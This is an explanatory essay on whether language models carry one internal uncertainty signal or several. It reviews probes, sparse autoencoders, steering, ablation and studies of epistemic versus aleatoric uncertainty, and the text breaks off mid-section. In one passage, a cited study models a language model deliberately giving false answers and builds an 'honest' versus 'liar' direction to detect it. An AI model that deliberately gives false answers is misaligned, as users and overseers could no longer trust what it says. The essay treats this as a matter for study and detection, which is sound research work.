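# Is There One Internal Uncertainty Feature or Many in Language Models?

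## What would it mean for a model to have one uncertainty feature?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and when it spreads that probability widely it is, in a plain statistical sense, uncertain. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside such networks, have found internal signals that track this uncertainty. Whether there is one such signal or several is an open question, because a model can be unsure for quite different reasons. Here are four prompts (some language models also take images):

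- "What was the middle name of Fargo's third postmaster?"
- "Suggest a name for a grey cat."
- "What is the speed limit here?", with a badly blurred photo of a road sign.
- "Is White's last move legal?", with the record of a board game that somebody invented this morning, in a notation of their own.

The postmaster question has a definite answer, but the model probably hasn't learned it. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from gaps in what the model has learned and that more data or training could reduce it. Naming a grey cat involves aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the question or the data. Hundreds of names are fine, so no amount of training would single out a correct one. Aleatoric uncertainty also includes ambiguity. The road sign produces perceptual uncertainty, which comes from a degraded, ambiguous or incomplete image, sound or video. The home-made game is an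 out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike anything in the model's training data.

These four kinds overlap, and much of the literature uses only two. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, count sensor noise as aleatoric and a mismatch between training and test data as epistemic. Under that scheme, the road sign and the cat are both aleatoric examples, and the board game and the postmaster are both epistemic. Researchers also dispute whether the epistemic/aleatoric split suits language models at all. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, instead group novel inputs with ambiguous and unanswerable ones, as problems with the input. It seems safest to treat the four kinds as causes of uncertainty that can occur together, and to leave open whether a model's activations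 distinguish them.

Unlike the other terms, out-of-distribution (OOD) describes the input rather than the model's state. A model can give a fully confident answer to a very unusual input, a failure that Kang and colleagues warn about. The term is also ambiguous, because a classifier trained on the model's activations has its own training data, so an input can be OOD for the classifier but ordinary for the model.

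### Measuring uncertainty from the output

The simplest measure of uncertainty is output entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to option i. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes it over the four answer letters of multiple-choice questions. With natural logarithms, entropy over four letters ranges from 0 to about 1.39, and a model that puts 97% on one letter and 1% on each of the others has an entropy of about 0.17.

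Entropy is harder to interpret for free text because the same answer can be written in different ways. If a model splits its probability between "10 cents" and "$0.10", its entropy over strings is high even though both strings give the same price. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures entropy over meanings instead. One samples several answers, groups together answers that imply each other (usually as judged by a small separate model), and computes H = −Σ P(g) log P(g) over the groups g. If ten samples split evenly between the two ways of writing the price, the entropy over strings is 0.69 and the semantic entropy is 0.

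For the prompts above, ten sampled names for the cat might all differ, which gives an entropy of log 10, or about 2.3. Ten guesses at the postmaster's middle name might also all differ and give the same entropy. We therefore can't tell from the entropy why the model is unsure.

In theory, one could separate the two cases by comparing many versions of the model, all consistent with the training data. Total entropy equals the average entropy within a version plus the disagreement between versions (technically, the mutual information between the answer and the model's parameters). If each version puts most of its probability on a different middle name, the disagreement term is large and the uncertainty is epistemic. If every version spreads its probability over the same hundred cat names, nearly all of the entropy is within versions, and that part is aleatoric. But Liang and colleagues point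 out that language models have far too many parameters for this calculation, so researchers can only approximate it.

Output measures can also miss uncertainty altogether. Liang and colleagues describe a maths question on which a small model's sampled answers agree but are wrong. Semantic entropy is low, yet the internal state of the model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. This illustration shows that such cases occur, but not how common they are.

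In another experiment, they trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer is ranked above a random incorrect one (0.5 is guessing). For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a classifier that used only the meanings of the greedy answer and twenty sampled ones reached 0.871. Adding token probabilities and internal states raised that to 0.908. On multiple-choice questions the gain was smaller, from 0.796 to 0.807. So token probabilities and internal states add some information beyond the answers' meanings, but not much when measured by how well they help predict correctness, which is different from uncertainty.

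### Uncertainty, correctness, and talk about uncertainty

A model can be confident when it is wrong and uncertain when it is right, so a study has to separate uncertainty from correctness to tell a signal of doubt from a signal of error. Patel and colleagues call the quarter of questions with the lowest output entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest "uncertain", drop the middle half, and split both groups by whether the model answered correctly. Comparing uncertain and confident answers that are both right holds correctness fixed, so any difference inside the model goes with uncertainty. Comparing wrong and right answers that are both confident holds confidence fixed, so any difference goes with correctness. However, harder questions produce both more entropy and different activations, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the features they find may partly reflect difficulty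 or subject matter.

*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025) trains classifiers to predict whether the model answered correctly, and calls the resulting vectors uncertainty directions. Using correctness as a proxy for uncertainty is reasonable if models mostly err when they are unsure. But confident and hesitant errors get the same label, so these vectors probably mix uncertainty with other things that correlate with error.

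Verbal confidence is the confidence that a model states in words or numbers, such as "I'm 90% sure". Training shapes these statements like any other output text. A model could write "90%" after every answer even if its output entropy varied widely from one answer to the next. Liang and colleagues note that stated confidence is often too high.

A feature that represents uncertainty as a topic is easy to mistake for one that represents the model's own uncertainty. For example, a model can complete the sentence "Historians still do not know who Jack the Ripper was" with great confidence. A feature that responds to words like "unknown" and "perhaps" would be active throughout that sentence, and also whenever the model processed somebody else's doubts. Finding such a feature therefore does not show that the model represents its own uncertainty.

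In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) built their uncertainty directions from published lists of words for doubt and certainty, so the directions might only detect such words. As one check, they counted the distinct doubt words in a model's written reasoning and used the count to predict errors. Among responses of similar length from the model Gemma 4, the word count had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance, while the score from the internal directions had 0.66. They also found that 77% of Gemma 4's reasoning texts contained no doubt words, and that their full uncertainty score still had an AUROC of 0.69 on those texts. That result can't be credited to the internal directions alone, because the full score multiplies the internal signal by output entropy, which doesn't need doubt words either.

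Their other check worked in reverse. For each category of uncertainty, they wrote twelve pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and contain no words expressing doubt. In one pair, a morning van and an evening van hold different numbers of crates. One prompt says that "it" was three-quarters full, and the other names the van. They averaged the difference in internal state over the twelve pairs, then looked up which of Qwen3.5's 248,320 tokens lay closest to the resulting direction. The token "ambiguous" came second and "ambiguity" fifth.

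That is a good result, since the prompts contained no such words. However, the researchers took the internal state at the marker that closes the model's reasoning, and the reasoning may have used those words. A different set of pairs avoids this problem, because for those they took the state at the end of the prompt. One of the pairs whose average difference lay closest to "dubious" compared a tag that gives a kitten's weight as 9 kilograms with one that gives 4. But doubting a tag is not quite the same as being unsure of one's own answer.

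### The tools

Inside a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token has a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is the residual stream. In the model Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 entries. One layer does this:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Layer l adds the outputs of its attention heads and its feed-forward network to the state vector. The attention heads mostly bring in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward network does further processing at the same token. Layers communicate only through this vector, so it is the natural place to look for a signal of uncertainty.

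A direction is a fixed vector v in the same space as the model's activations. The dot product s = v·h measures how far an activation h points along v. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the activations encode, often as a direction. Researchers compare two directions u and v using cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

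A linear probe is a small classifier on the activations:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p can be read as a probability. The researcher collects activations labeled "the model was unsure" or "the model was sure", then fits the vector w and the number b without changing the model. The fitted w is a candidate for the uncertainty direction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that this line of work flourished between 2016 and 2019, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. A probe can detect a property that no later layer uses.

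A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

z = ReLU(E(h − c) + b), then ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero (some SAEs use another rule). Training pushes the reconstruction ĥ towards h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each column of D is the direction of one SAE feature, and the matching entry of z is that feature's activation. The SAEs that Patel and colleagues use for Llama-3.1-8B have 32,768 features per layer, eight times the number of dimensions in h. Researchers then have to work out which features, if any, relate to uncertainty.

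Probes and SAEs only establish correlations. To find out whether the model uses a signal, one has to interfere with it. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

If the model starts hedging on questions it normally answers flatly, then pushing along v is enough to produce hedging. Braun and colleagues set the dose α as a fraction of the activation's own length, which makes doses comparable across layers and models. Ablation removes the signal instead:

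h′ = h − (v·h)v

If v has length 1, this removes the activation's component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. For a single SAE feature, the equivalent is h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's direction and zᵢ its activation. If the model then stops hedging, its hedging depended on that signal. Researchers can similarly ablate a whole attention head or feed-forward network by removing what it adds to the stream.

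### Four versions of the claim

"The model has one uncertainty feature" could mean at least four things.

On the strongest reading, the postmaster, cat, road sign and board game examples all move the residual stream along the same direction, v, and the kinds of uncertainty differ only in what triggers that movement.

On a more modest reading, each kind of uncertainty has its own direction, but all the directions lie in a *shared subspace* of low dimension, say three dimensions out of 4,096. Braun and colleagues propose a subspace of this type, U-Space, with one direction each for ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Four directions never span more than four dimensions, so four categories will always fit into a four-dimensional subspace. The claim is interesting only if directions from many other datasets, or from kinds of uncertainty not used to build the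 subspace, also fall inside it. Braun and colleagues make the axes of U-Space perpendicular with an explicit mathematical step, so the right angles between them don't show that the categories are separate in the model.

The prompt pairs with the vans are more informative because they don't involve that step. The directions for ambiguity, conflicting evidence and incompleteness had pairwise cosines of 0.51, 0.60 and 0.65, which are far from 1 and very far from 0. The average of the three directions would have a cosine of about 0.85 with each of them, so they have a lot in common. It is harder to judge how much of that is uncertainty, because the sample prompts for all three are sums with no determinate answer, and "this sum cannot be done" may be most of what they share. The incompleteness prompts also leave a number out of the question (a handling charge that nobody recorded), whereas in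 the postmaster's case the question is complete and the model lacks the information.

Separate uncertainty signals could also feed a *shared circuit*, a set of attention heads and feed-forward units that together do one job. The model might represent uncertainty from a missing fact and uncertainty from a blurred sign along unrelated directions in its middle layers, while the same later heads respond to either one and raise the probability of "I'm not sure".

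Finally, one trained probe might read the signals together even if they share nothing inside the model. This *shared readout* depends as much on the probe as on the model. It might still be enough for an overseer who only wants an alarm.

Some of these meanings imply others, but they don't form a strict order from weakest to strongest. A single direction is a one-dimensional subspace, and one probe can read it. But different attention heads could respond to that direction in different contexts, so a shared direction does not guarantee a shared circuit. A shared circuit could also use a large subspace.

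The table lists the tests relevant to each claim. "Transfer" means that a probe or direction found on one dataset works on another without retraining.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Cosines near 1 between the directions for different kinds, after allowing for noise; good transfer from each kind to the others; steering along the direction produces every kind of unsure behaviour | Ablating the direction for one kind leaves the other kinds intact |
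| Shared subspace | Directions from new datasets fall inside a subspace built from old ones; ablating the whole subspace affects every kind | Each new kind needs new dimensions |
| Shared circuit | Ablating the same heads or feed-forward units changes hedging for every kind; steering along each kind's direction activates the same units | Hedging on each kind depends on different components |
| Shared readout | One probe, trained on a mixture, does well on every kind in the mixture | No single probe does well on all of them |

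### A probe that works everywhere, and two features

Suppose a model's residual stream has only three dimensions. A knowledge gap moves it to (1,0,0), and ambiguity moves it to (0,1,0). It stays at (0,0,0) when there is no uncertainty. This model has two uncertainty features, and their cosine similarity is 0.

A probe trained on a mixture of both kinds will find something like w = (1,1,0)/√2, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each feature. The score w·h is 0.71 for a knowledge gap, 0.71 for ambiguity and 0 when the model is sure, so the probe detects both kinds perfectly. The probe is just a shared readout of the two features, but a researcher who saw only its scores could easily conclude that the model has a general uncertainty feature.

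Steering along w would not expose the mistake. It adds equal amounts of both features, so the model might both admit ignorance and ask what the question means, just as one would expect from a single general signal. Ablation does better. Removing w from the knowledge-gap state leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0), and removing it from the ambiguity state leaves (−0.5, 0.5, 0). The probe now scores both at zero, but the two states are still different from each other and from the sure state, so another probe could tell all three apart. The most direct test is to train on one kind alone. A probe that has only seen knowledge gaps finds (1,0,0) and gives ambiguity a score of zero. (This assumes a clean training set. If the trivia questions include some ambiguous ones, the probe drifts back towards w.)

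### Near-perpendicular probes, and one feature

Noise in the probes can just as easily make one uncertainty feature look like several. Suppose a model has a single uncertainty direction s, of length 1. Two probes are trained on different datasets, and each learns s plus noise of length 3, because a probe trained on limited data picks up many accidental patterns. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular to s and to each other. The dot product of the two probes is therefore about 1, and each has a length of about √(1 + 9) = √10, so their cosine similarity is about 1/10 = 0.1.

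So two probes for the same feature look nearly unrelated, even though both can work well. Suppose being unsure moves the activation 6 units along s, and activations otherwise vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Each probe then has an AUROC of about 0.91 on both its own dataset and the other one, so the probes transfer very well despite having a cosine of 0.1. Cohen and colleagues found cosines near zero between most of their probes from different datasets, but that alone does not settle whether the model has one feature or many.

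There are ways to check whether noise explains the low cosine. A cosine of 0.1 is small, but it is about six times the typical size for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Averaging sixteen such probes reduces the length of the noise to 0.75 and gives a direction whose cosine with s is 0.8. The simplest check is to train two probes on separate samples from the *same* dataset and use their cosine as the benchmark. In this example that cosine would also be 0.1, which would mean the two researchers' probes are as similar as the noise allows.

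## Does the model represent missing knowledge and open-ended questions differently?

Ten guesses at the postmaster's middle name can have the same entropy as ten names for a grey cat, although the first case involves missing knowledge and the second an open-ended question. If the model represents the two cases differently, a probe should be able to use its activations to distinguish them. But training the probe requires examples labeled by kind of uncertainty, and the standard definition of the two kinds is very hard to apply to a language model.

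That definition is the Bayesian split described earlier, of total entropy into the average entropy within a version of the model and the disagreement between versions. Each version is one setting of the parameters θ that fits the training data. For a prompt x and an answer y,

H(y | x) = E_θ[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x)

The first term on the right, the expected conditional entropy, is the aleatoric part. The second, the mutual information, is the epistemic part.

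Suppose only two settings fit the data, and they are equally plausible. On a yes/no question, one puts all its probability on "yes" and the other puts all of it on "no". The averaged prediction is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69. Each setting's own prediction has zero entropy, so all of the 0.69 is epistemic. If both settings had predicted 50/50, the average would be the same, but all of the 0.69 would be aleatoric.

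One could roughly estimate the epistemic part by training several language models from scratch and comparing them, but training even one is expensive, and a handful would cover very few of the possibilities. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) state in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* that the mutual information has no tractable estimator at this scale, so they replace it with the variance of a token's probability p across parameter settings. They approximate this variance by ‖∇_θ p‖², the squared length of the gradient of p with respect to the parameters, which roughly measures how much p would change if the parameters changed slightly. This method needs only one trained model, but it accounts only for small changes and treats every parameter as equally uncertain.

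### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, labeled tokens on which a small model was unsure by running the same text through a much larger model. If the larger model was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic, since more capacity and training could evidently remove it. If the larger model was also unsure, they counted it as aleatoric. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one continuation, while "Vänern is" has many.

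Ahdritz and colleagues mainly used LLaMA 7B (7 billion parameters) as the small model, and LLaMA 30B or 65B as the larger one. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so the larger model couldn't have memorized it. Because the two models' entropies correlate strongly, a probe could succeed just by reading off the small model's entropy. To prevent this, the researchers trained separate probes for narrow bands of entropy. In the main experiment, they kept only tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, about the uncertainty of a choice among four to eight equally likely options. The probe had to predict whether the larger model's entropy was close to zero or in that same band. They also balanced the preceding tokens across the two classes, so the probe couldn't rely on a rule like "anything can follow a full stop".

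A linear probe on the small model's activations had an AUROC of 0.94 with the 30B model as the reference and 0.93 with the 65B model. The best threshold on the small model's own entropy reached 0.54, so the precaution worked. For Pythia 1.4B, paired with Pythia 12B, the probe reached 0.87. A stronger baseline retrained the small model's output layer to imitate the larger model and used the resulting entropy. It reached 0.63 to 0.66 for LLaMA and 0.75 for Pythia. These tests are easier than real use because they leave out tokens on which the larger model's entropy falls between the two classes. Including those tokens lowered accuracy for the 7B/65B pair from about 85% to about 75%.

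The LLaMA probes also worked on text unlike their training data. After training only on Wikipedia, they scored 0.79 to 0.82 on computer code, 0.79 to 0.81 on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, and 0.88 on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They therefore can't have relied mainly on quirks of Wikipedia. The Pythia probe did worse, scoring 0.67 on code.

Every token in the test had about the same entropy, so the probe could have succeeded without measuring uncertainty, just by detecting that the text required one particular continuation. The result therefore doesn't establish that the probe found a direction for epistemic uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues observe that the tokens they count as epistemic tend to be things like dates, people and technical vocabulary, as we would expect if the probe was detecting text of this kind.

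Suppose the activations have one coordinate for how unsure the model is and another for whether the question has a single answer. The postmaster example is at (1,1), the cat example is at (1,0), and a well-known fact is at (0,1). This model has one uncertainty feature that covers both kinds of uncertainty, but a probe on the second coordinate would still separate the postmaster from the cat perfectly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that activations contain more than the amount of uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether the model has one uncertainty direction or two. The transfer tests don't settle this either, because they changed the type of text but kept the task the same. A better test would train a probe to separate "sure" from "unsure" on text with single answers, then test it on open-ended text.

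As Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge, the labels are also imperfect because the larger model lacks some knowledge too. LLaMA 65B probably doesn't know the middle name of Fargo's third postmaster either, and if so, this method would put the postmaster example in the same class as the cat example. In practice, "epistemic" here means that a model four to nine times the size would be confident, so the boundary depends on which larger model is used.

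They also looked for the distinction in the small model's behaviour, without a probe. They expected a hint to make the model more certain when it lacked a fact, but not when the text was open-ended. For each of the model's top guesses for the next token, they wrote out the prompt with that guess filled in, added a marker for the start of a new document, and repeated the original prompt. If the entropy fell sharply after at least one of these hints, they predicted that the uncertainty was epistemic.

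For LLaMA 7B, this method predicted the 30B model's confidence with an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.56 for plain entropy. It failed on Pythia, scoring 0.53 to 0.54. It was also fragile. In a separate comparison on LLaMA 7B, removing the marker between the two copies lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.56. Still, the LLaMA result suggests that the model sometimes *acts* differently in the two cases, which the probes can't show.

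### Ambiguous questions, and what the model knows about them

Researchers can create labels for ambiguity by making clear questions ambiguous. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite medical questions so that they left out essential details, used vaguer words or mildly contradicted themselves. They have in mind questions like "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?", where the right answer depends on the patient. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the true distribution of answers given the question, and treat it as high for the rewritten questions and low for the originals.

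They then trained a linear probe at each layer to separate the two groups, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC of 0.9998 on MedQA. On the same questions, semantic entropy scored 0.55 and a method that prompts the model for a rating scored 0.83. The lowest probe score in the main comparison, which covered four models and three datasets, was 0.89. When they trained the probe on one medical dataset and tested it on another, no score fell below 0.85.

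An AUROC of 0.9998 is suspiciously high. All the clear questions are originals and all the ambiguous ones are GPT-4o's rewrites, so a probe could do very well by detecting GPT-4o's style, or the absence of ages and lab values. Transfer between the datasets doesn't rule this out, because GPT-4o wrote the ambiguous questions in all of them. Human reviewers confirmed that the rewrites were ambiguous, fluent and on topic, which supports the labels but doesn't show what the probe detects. Clear questions that GPT-4o had reworded without making them vague would be a much better comparison group. Liu and colleagues give one encouraging example from outside the benchmark. A user's question about an itchy rash scored 0.82, and 0.39 after the user explained that the rash had followed a new lotion. But this is a single example, and the second version was also a lot longer.

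Even a perfect detector of ambiguous wording might not detect the model's uncertainty. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, argue that ambiguity depends partly on what the model knows. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has learned about both films has a reason to ask which one the user means, but a model that has learned about only one has a single answer to give.

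They call the set of all correct answers W(x) and define a smaller set, M(x), as the correct answers to which the model gives non-negligible probability. A question has *world ambiguity* if W(x) has at least two members and *model ambiguity* if M(x) does. To estimate M(x), they ask the model to list plausible answers and write a more specific question for each one, then ask it each of those questions afresh. They keep an answer if the model reliably gives it again.

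They tried this on four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.5. The larger models could reach more of the valid answers, but even the strongest could reach far fewer than the dataset listed. Most existing ambiguity detectors predicted model ambiguity at close to chance, although earlier studies had found that they predict world ambiguity well.

The medical probe probably detects the wording of a question rather than how many answers the model assigns substantial probability to. It matches its labels almost perfectly in all four models. Those labels depend only on the wording, so they are the same for every model, even though the models' accuracy on the vague MedQA questions ranged from 36% to 61%.

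I wouldn't go as far as treating model ambiguity as the whole story, though.

A model might have learned that there are two Jungle Book films without learning who voiced the snake in either. M(x) would then be empty, even though the model should still be uncertain which film the user meant. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out such cases.

Behaviour is a poor guide here as well, because a model may fail to ask for clarification even if its activations carry signs of ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked ten models to judge whether questions were ambiguous. Most correctly flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but many also flagged clear questions, so their judgment was worse than that range suggests. When the same models had to answer the questions, they nearly always answered directly. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification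 most often, did so on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions.

### Can epistemic uncertainty be split further?

Missing knowledge may be too broad a category. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proposes three components of uncertainty when a model answers questions about a supplied text. The model might rely on what it learned in training instead of the text (context reliance), fail to extract the relevant information (context comprehension), or deliberately give a false answer (honesty).

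They start from a different decomposition, which compares the model's distribution P with an ideal distribution P*:

−Σ P*(y) ln P(y) = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P)

The entropy of the ideal distribution is the aleatoric part. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the ideal ones, is the epistemic part. Ahdritz and colleagues in effect used a larger model as P*. Bakman and colleagues instead imagine the *same* model with the best possible prompt. The two then share all their weights and differ only in their activations, which gives a bound:

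KL(P* ‖ P) ≤ 2‖W‖ ‖h* − h‖

Here h and h* are the final-layer states of the actual and ideal models, and W is the matrix that turns those states into token scores. One can write h* − h as a sum of gaps along many feature directions, and the hypothesis is that the three features above account for most of this difference.

They found the directions by running the model on pairs of contrasting prompts and taking the main direction of the differences. For honesty, the instructions were "be honest" and "be a liar". For context reliance, they told the model to look at the context in one prompt and to use its own knowledge in the other. For comprehension, they added the correct answer to one copy of the text. Their final score is a weighted sum of the three features, with weights fitted to 256 answers labeled right or wrong.

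The evaluation used the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much accuracy improves as the answers with the highest uncertainty scores are discarded. It is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ordering. For Llama-3.1-8B on questions about scientific papers, the combined score reached a PRR of 0.65, compared with 0.60 for a classifier trained directly on the activations and 0.43 for semantic entropy. Three random directions with fitted weights reached 0.35.

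This works well as an error detector, but it is weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty has three parts, because three noisy measurements of one signal would produce much the same results. If the features captured different failures, combining them should help a lot, and it mostly didn't. On the scientific papers, the honesty feature alone reached 0.62. On HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several passages, the comprehension feature alone reached 0.67, the same as all three together. The best feature also changed with the model and dataset, which Bakman and colleagues attribute to randomness in the small labeled samples.

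The score also follows only loosely from the theory. Nobody can compute h*, so the method assumes that each ideal feature value is a fixed multiple of the actual one. This makes the "gap" an ordinary weighted score fitted to correctness, which mixes uncertainty with error. And because the same ideal prompt must serve for all questions, it can't supply every missing fact, so even a perfectly prompted model wouldn't produce the postmaster's middle name. This hardly matters when the answer is in the supplied text, but it means the method covers a narrower problem than missing knowledge in general.

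### Matched questions with different sources of uncertainty

In most comparisons between kinds of uncertainty, the questions also differ in topic, length and style. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using 539 triplets of related questions. The first question in each triplet accepts several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The second adds enough detail to leave a single correct answer, so any uncertainty should come from what the model doesn't know. The third removes something essential from the single-answer question, for instance by replacing a named region with "that region". GPT-5 wrote the questions, and human annotators checked and corrected them.

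They tested twenty uncertainty scores on three models. The table gives the best score in each setting, with its PRR.

| Model | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Semantic density, 0.74 | Sequence entropy, 0.64 | Semantic density, 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Token entropy × disagreement, 0.62 | Token entropy × disagreement, 0.50 | Number of distinct meanings, 0.53 |
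| Qwen-2.5-14B | Token entropy × disagreement, 0.58 | Token entropy, 0.57 | Verbal confidence, 0.56 |

Semantic density measures how much probability lies on sampled answers close in meaning to the chosen one, while sequence entropy averages the negative log-probability of whole sampled answers. For Llama, semantic density scored higher than sequence entropy on single-answer questions (0.74) but lower on questions with several valid answers (0.53). For Qwen, verbal confidence was the best measure when some questions were ambiguous but one of the weaker ones when several answers were valid.

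A model that spreads its probability evenly over N good answers, such as names for a cat, gets an uncertainty score of log N even if it has nothing left to learn. Ambiguous questions can get scores that are too low, because the model often settles on one interpretation and repeats it across samples.

But the rankings also change because the definition of a correct response changes. On ambiguous questions, Goloburda and colleagues count only a request for clarification or a refusal as correct. The three models asked for clarification on 3.5%, 0% and 0.7% of these questions, so nearly every ambiguous question counts as an error. A score therefore does well in the mixed setting largely by ranking ambiguous questions above clear ones.

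All twenty scores use the model's outputs, including the confidence it states when asked. The study therefore shows that no single output score works best for every source of uncertainty, but it doesn't show how many signals there are in the activations. The triplets would suit an experiment that trains a probe on the single-answer questions and tests it on the ones with several valid answers, with topic held roughly constant. The ambiguous questions would need more care, since a probe could detect phrases like "that region" instead of uncertainty.

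### Are there really two kinds?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, object to the distinction, at least for chatbots. They point out that researchers define the two kinds of uncertainty in contradictory ways. In the earlier example, one plausible setting answers "yes" and another answers "no". If epistemic uncertainty is defined as disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum. If it is defined by how many models remain plausible, it is close to its minimum, because only two are left. If it is defined as distance from the training data, the example doesn't contain enough information to tell.

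Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. When they fit a straight line to data that follow a curve, more data will never remove the remaining error, so some call it aleatoric. Others call it epistemic, because a more flexible model would remove it.

Conversation makes the boundary even less clear. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out and doesn't name a country, the uncertainty is irreducible given that question, but the chatbot can reduce it by asking which country the user means. Similarly, in the medical study, Liu and colleagues define ambiguity as irreducible uncertainty but build a system to reduce it by asking for details.

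These are good reasons to distrust the labels, and Kirchhof and colleagues sensibly recommend that anyone who uses the terms define them. But a model may still represent the postmaster and the cat differently, and researchers can test this by comparing its activations on the two prompts, without using either label. If two researchers train probes under different definitions and call both results "epistemic", they may mistake a difference in labeling for a difference inside the model.

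Their empirical objection sounds more damaging. They report rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, where 1 means that both estimates put the examples in exactly the same order. If the two quantities almost always rise and fall together, looking for separate representations may seem to have little point.

The figure comes from Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, a 2024 study of image classifiers, not language models. They ran their main experiments with ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and a second set on the smaller CIFAR-10. They used the formula at the start of this section to split the total entropy for twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, such as training several networks. The correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.78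 to 0.99 on ImageNet, and was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10.

Some correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable because ImageNet contains relatively few training examples of ambiguous images, so ambiguous images are also unfamiliar. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the decomposition formulas. An appendix to *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* suggests that this happens because both estimates come from the same output scores, which limits how far they can differ. *Measuring Uncertainty Disentanglement Error in Classification* (2024) finds that the entropy-based formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty better than an alternative called Gaussian logits.

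The benchmark that supplied the 0.8-to-0.999 figure also contains two uncertainty estimates with a correlation of only 0.15. One came from the outputs of an ordinary classifier, and the other, the Mahalanobis method, measured how far an image's internal activations lay from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis method was the best at detecting corrupted images and had essentially no correlation with how much human annotators disagreed about an image's label. However, the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared on more severe ones. Distance from the training data is also only one of the competing definitions of epistemic uncertainty.

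So the correlation is evidence against a family of estimators, but very little evidence against separate representations in language models. It is also a reason for caution when training probes, because obscure questions are often badly worded too, and a "missing knowledge" probe trained on an ordinary question set could easily respond to ambiguity.

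## Do uncertainty probes trained on one subject work on others?

A "missing knowledge" probe that has partly learned to detect bad wording should do worse on questions where bad wording isn't a factor. Testing the probe on another dataset can reveal this mistake. Such transfer tests are also the most common evidence on whether a model has one uncertainty signal, since a probe for a single shared signal should work on trivia, maths and programming. Published results range from near-perfect transfer to scores well below chance.

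Cohen and colleagues make the most direct case that models have many uncertainty signals. They used sixteen datasets in six groups: common sense, fact lookup, questions with a list of answers, school science, maths word problems and programming. They mainly tested models that had only been pretrained: Llama (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Qwen (7 and 14 billion). They counted an answer as correct if the model's most probable next token matched the reference answer. They fitted a separate logistic probe for every model, layer and dataset, using the model's state just before it answered.

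At the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were 76% accurate on TriviaQA (trivia questions), 71% on SVAMP (simple arithmetic stories), 59% on Natural Questions (real search queries) and 58% on GSM8K (harder maths problems). Cohen and colleagues compare these figures with a baseline of 50%, which is fair only if the model is right about half the time. If the model gets 70% of the questions wrong, always predicting an error would be 70% accurate. Some of these probes may therefore have learned very little, in which case they would have nothing to transfer to other subjects.

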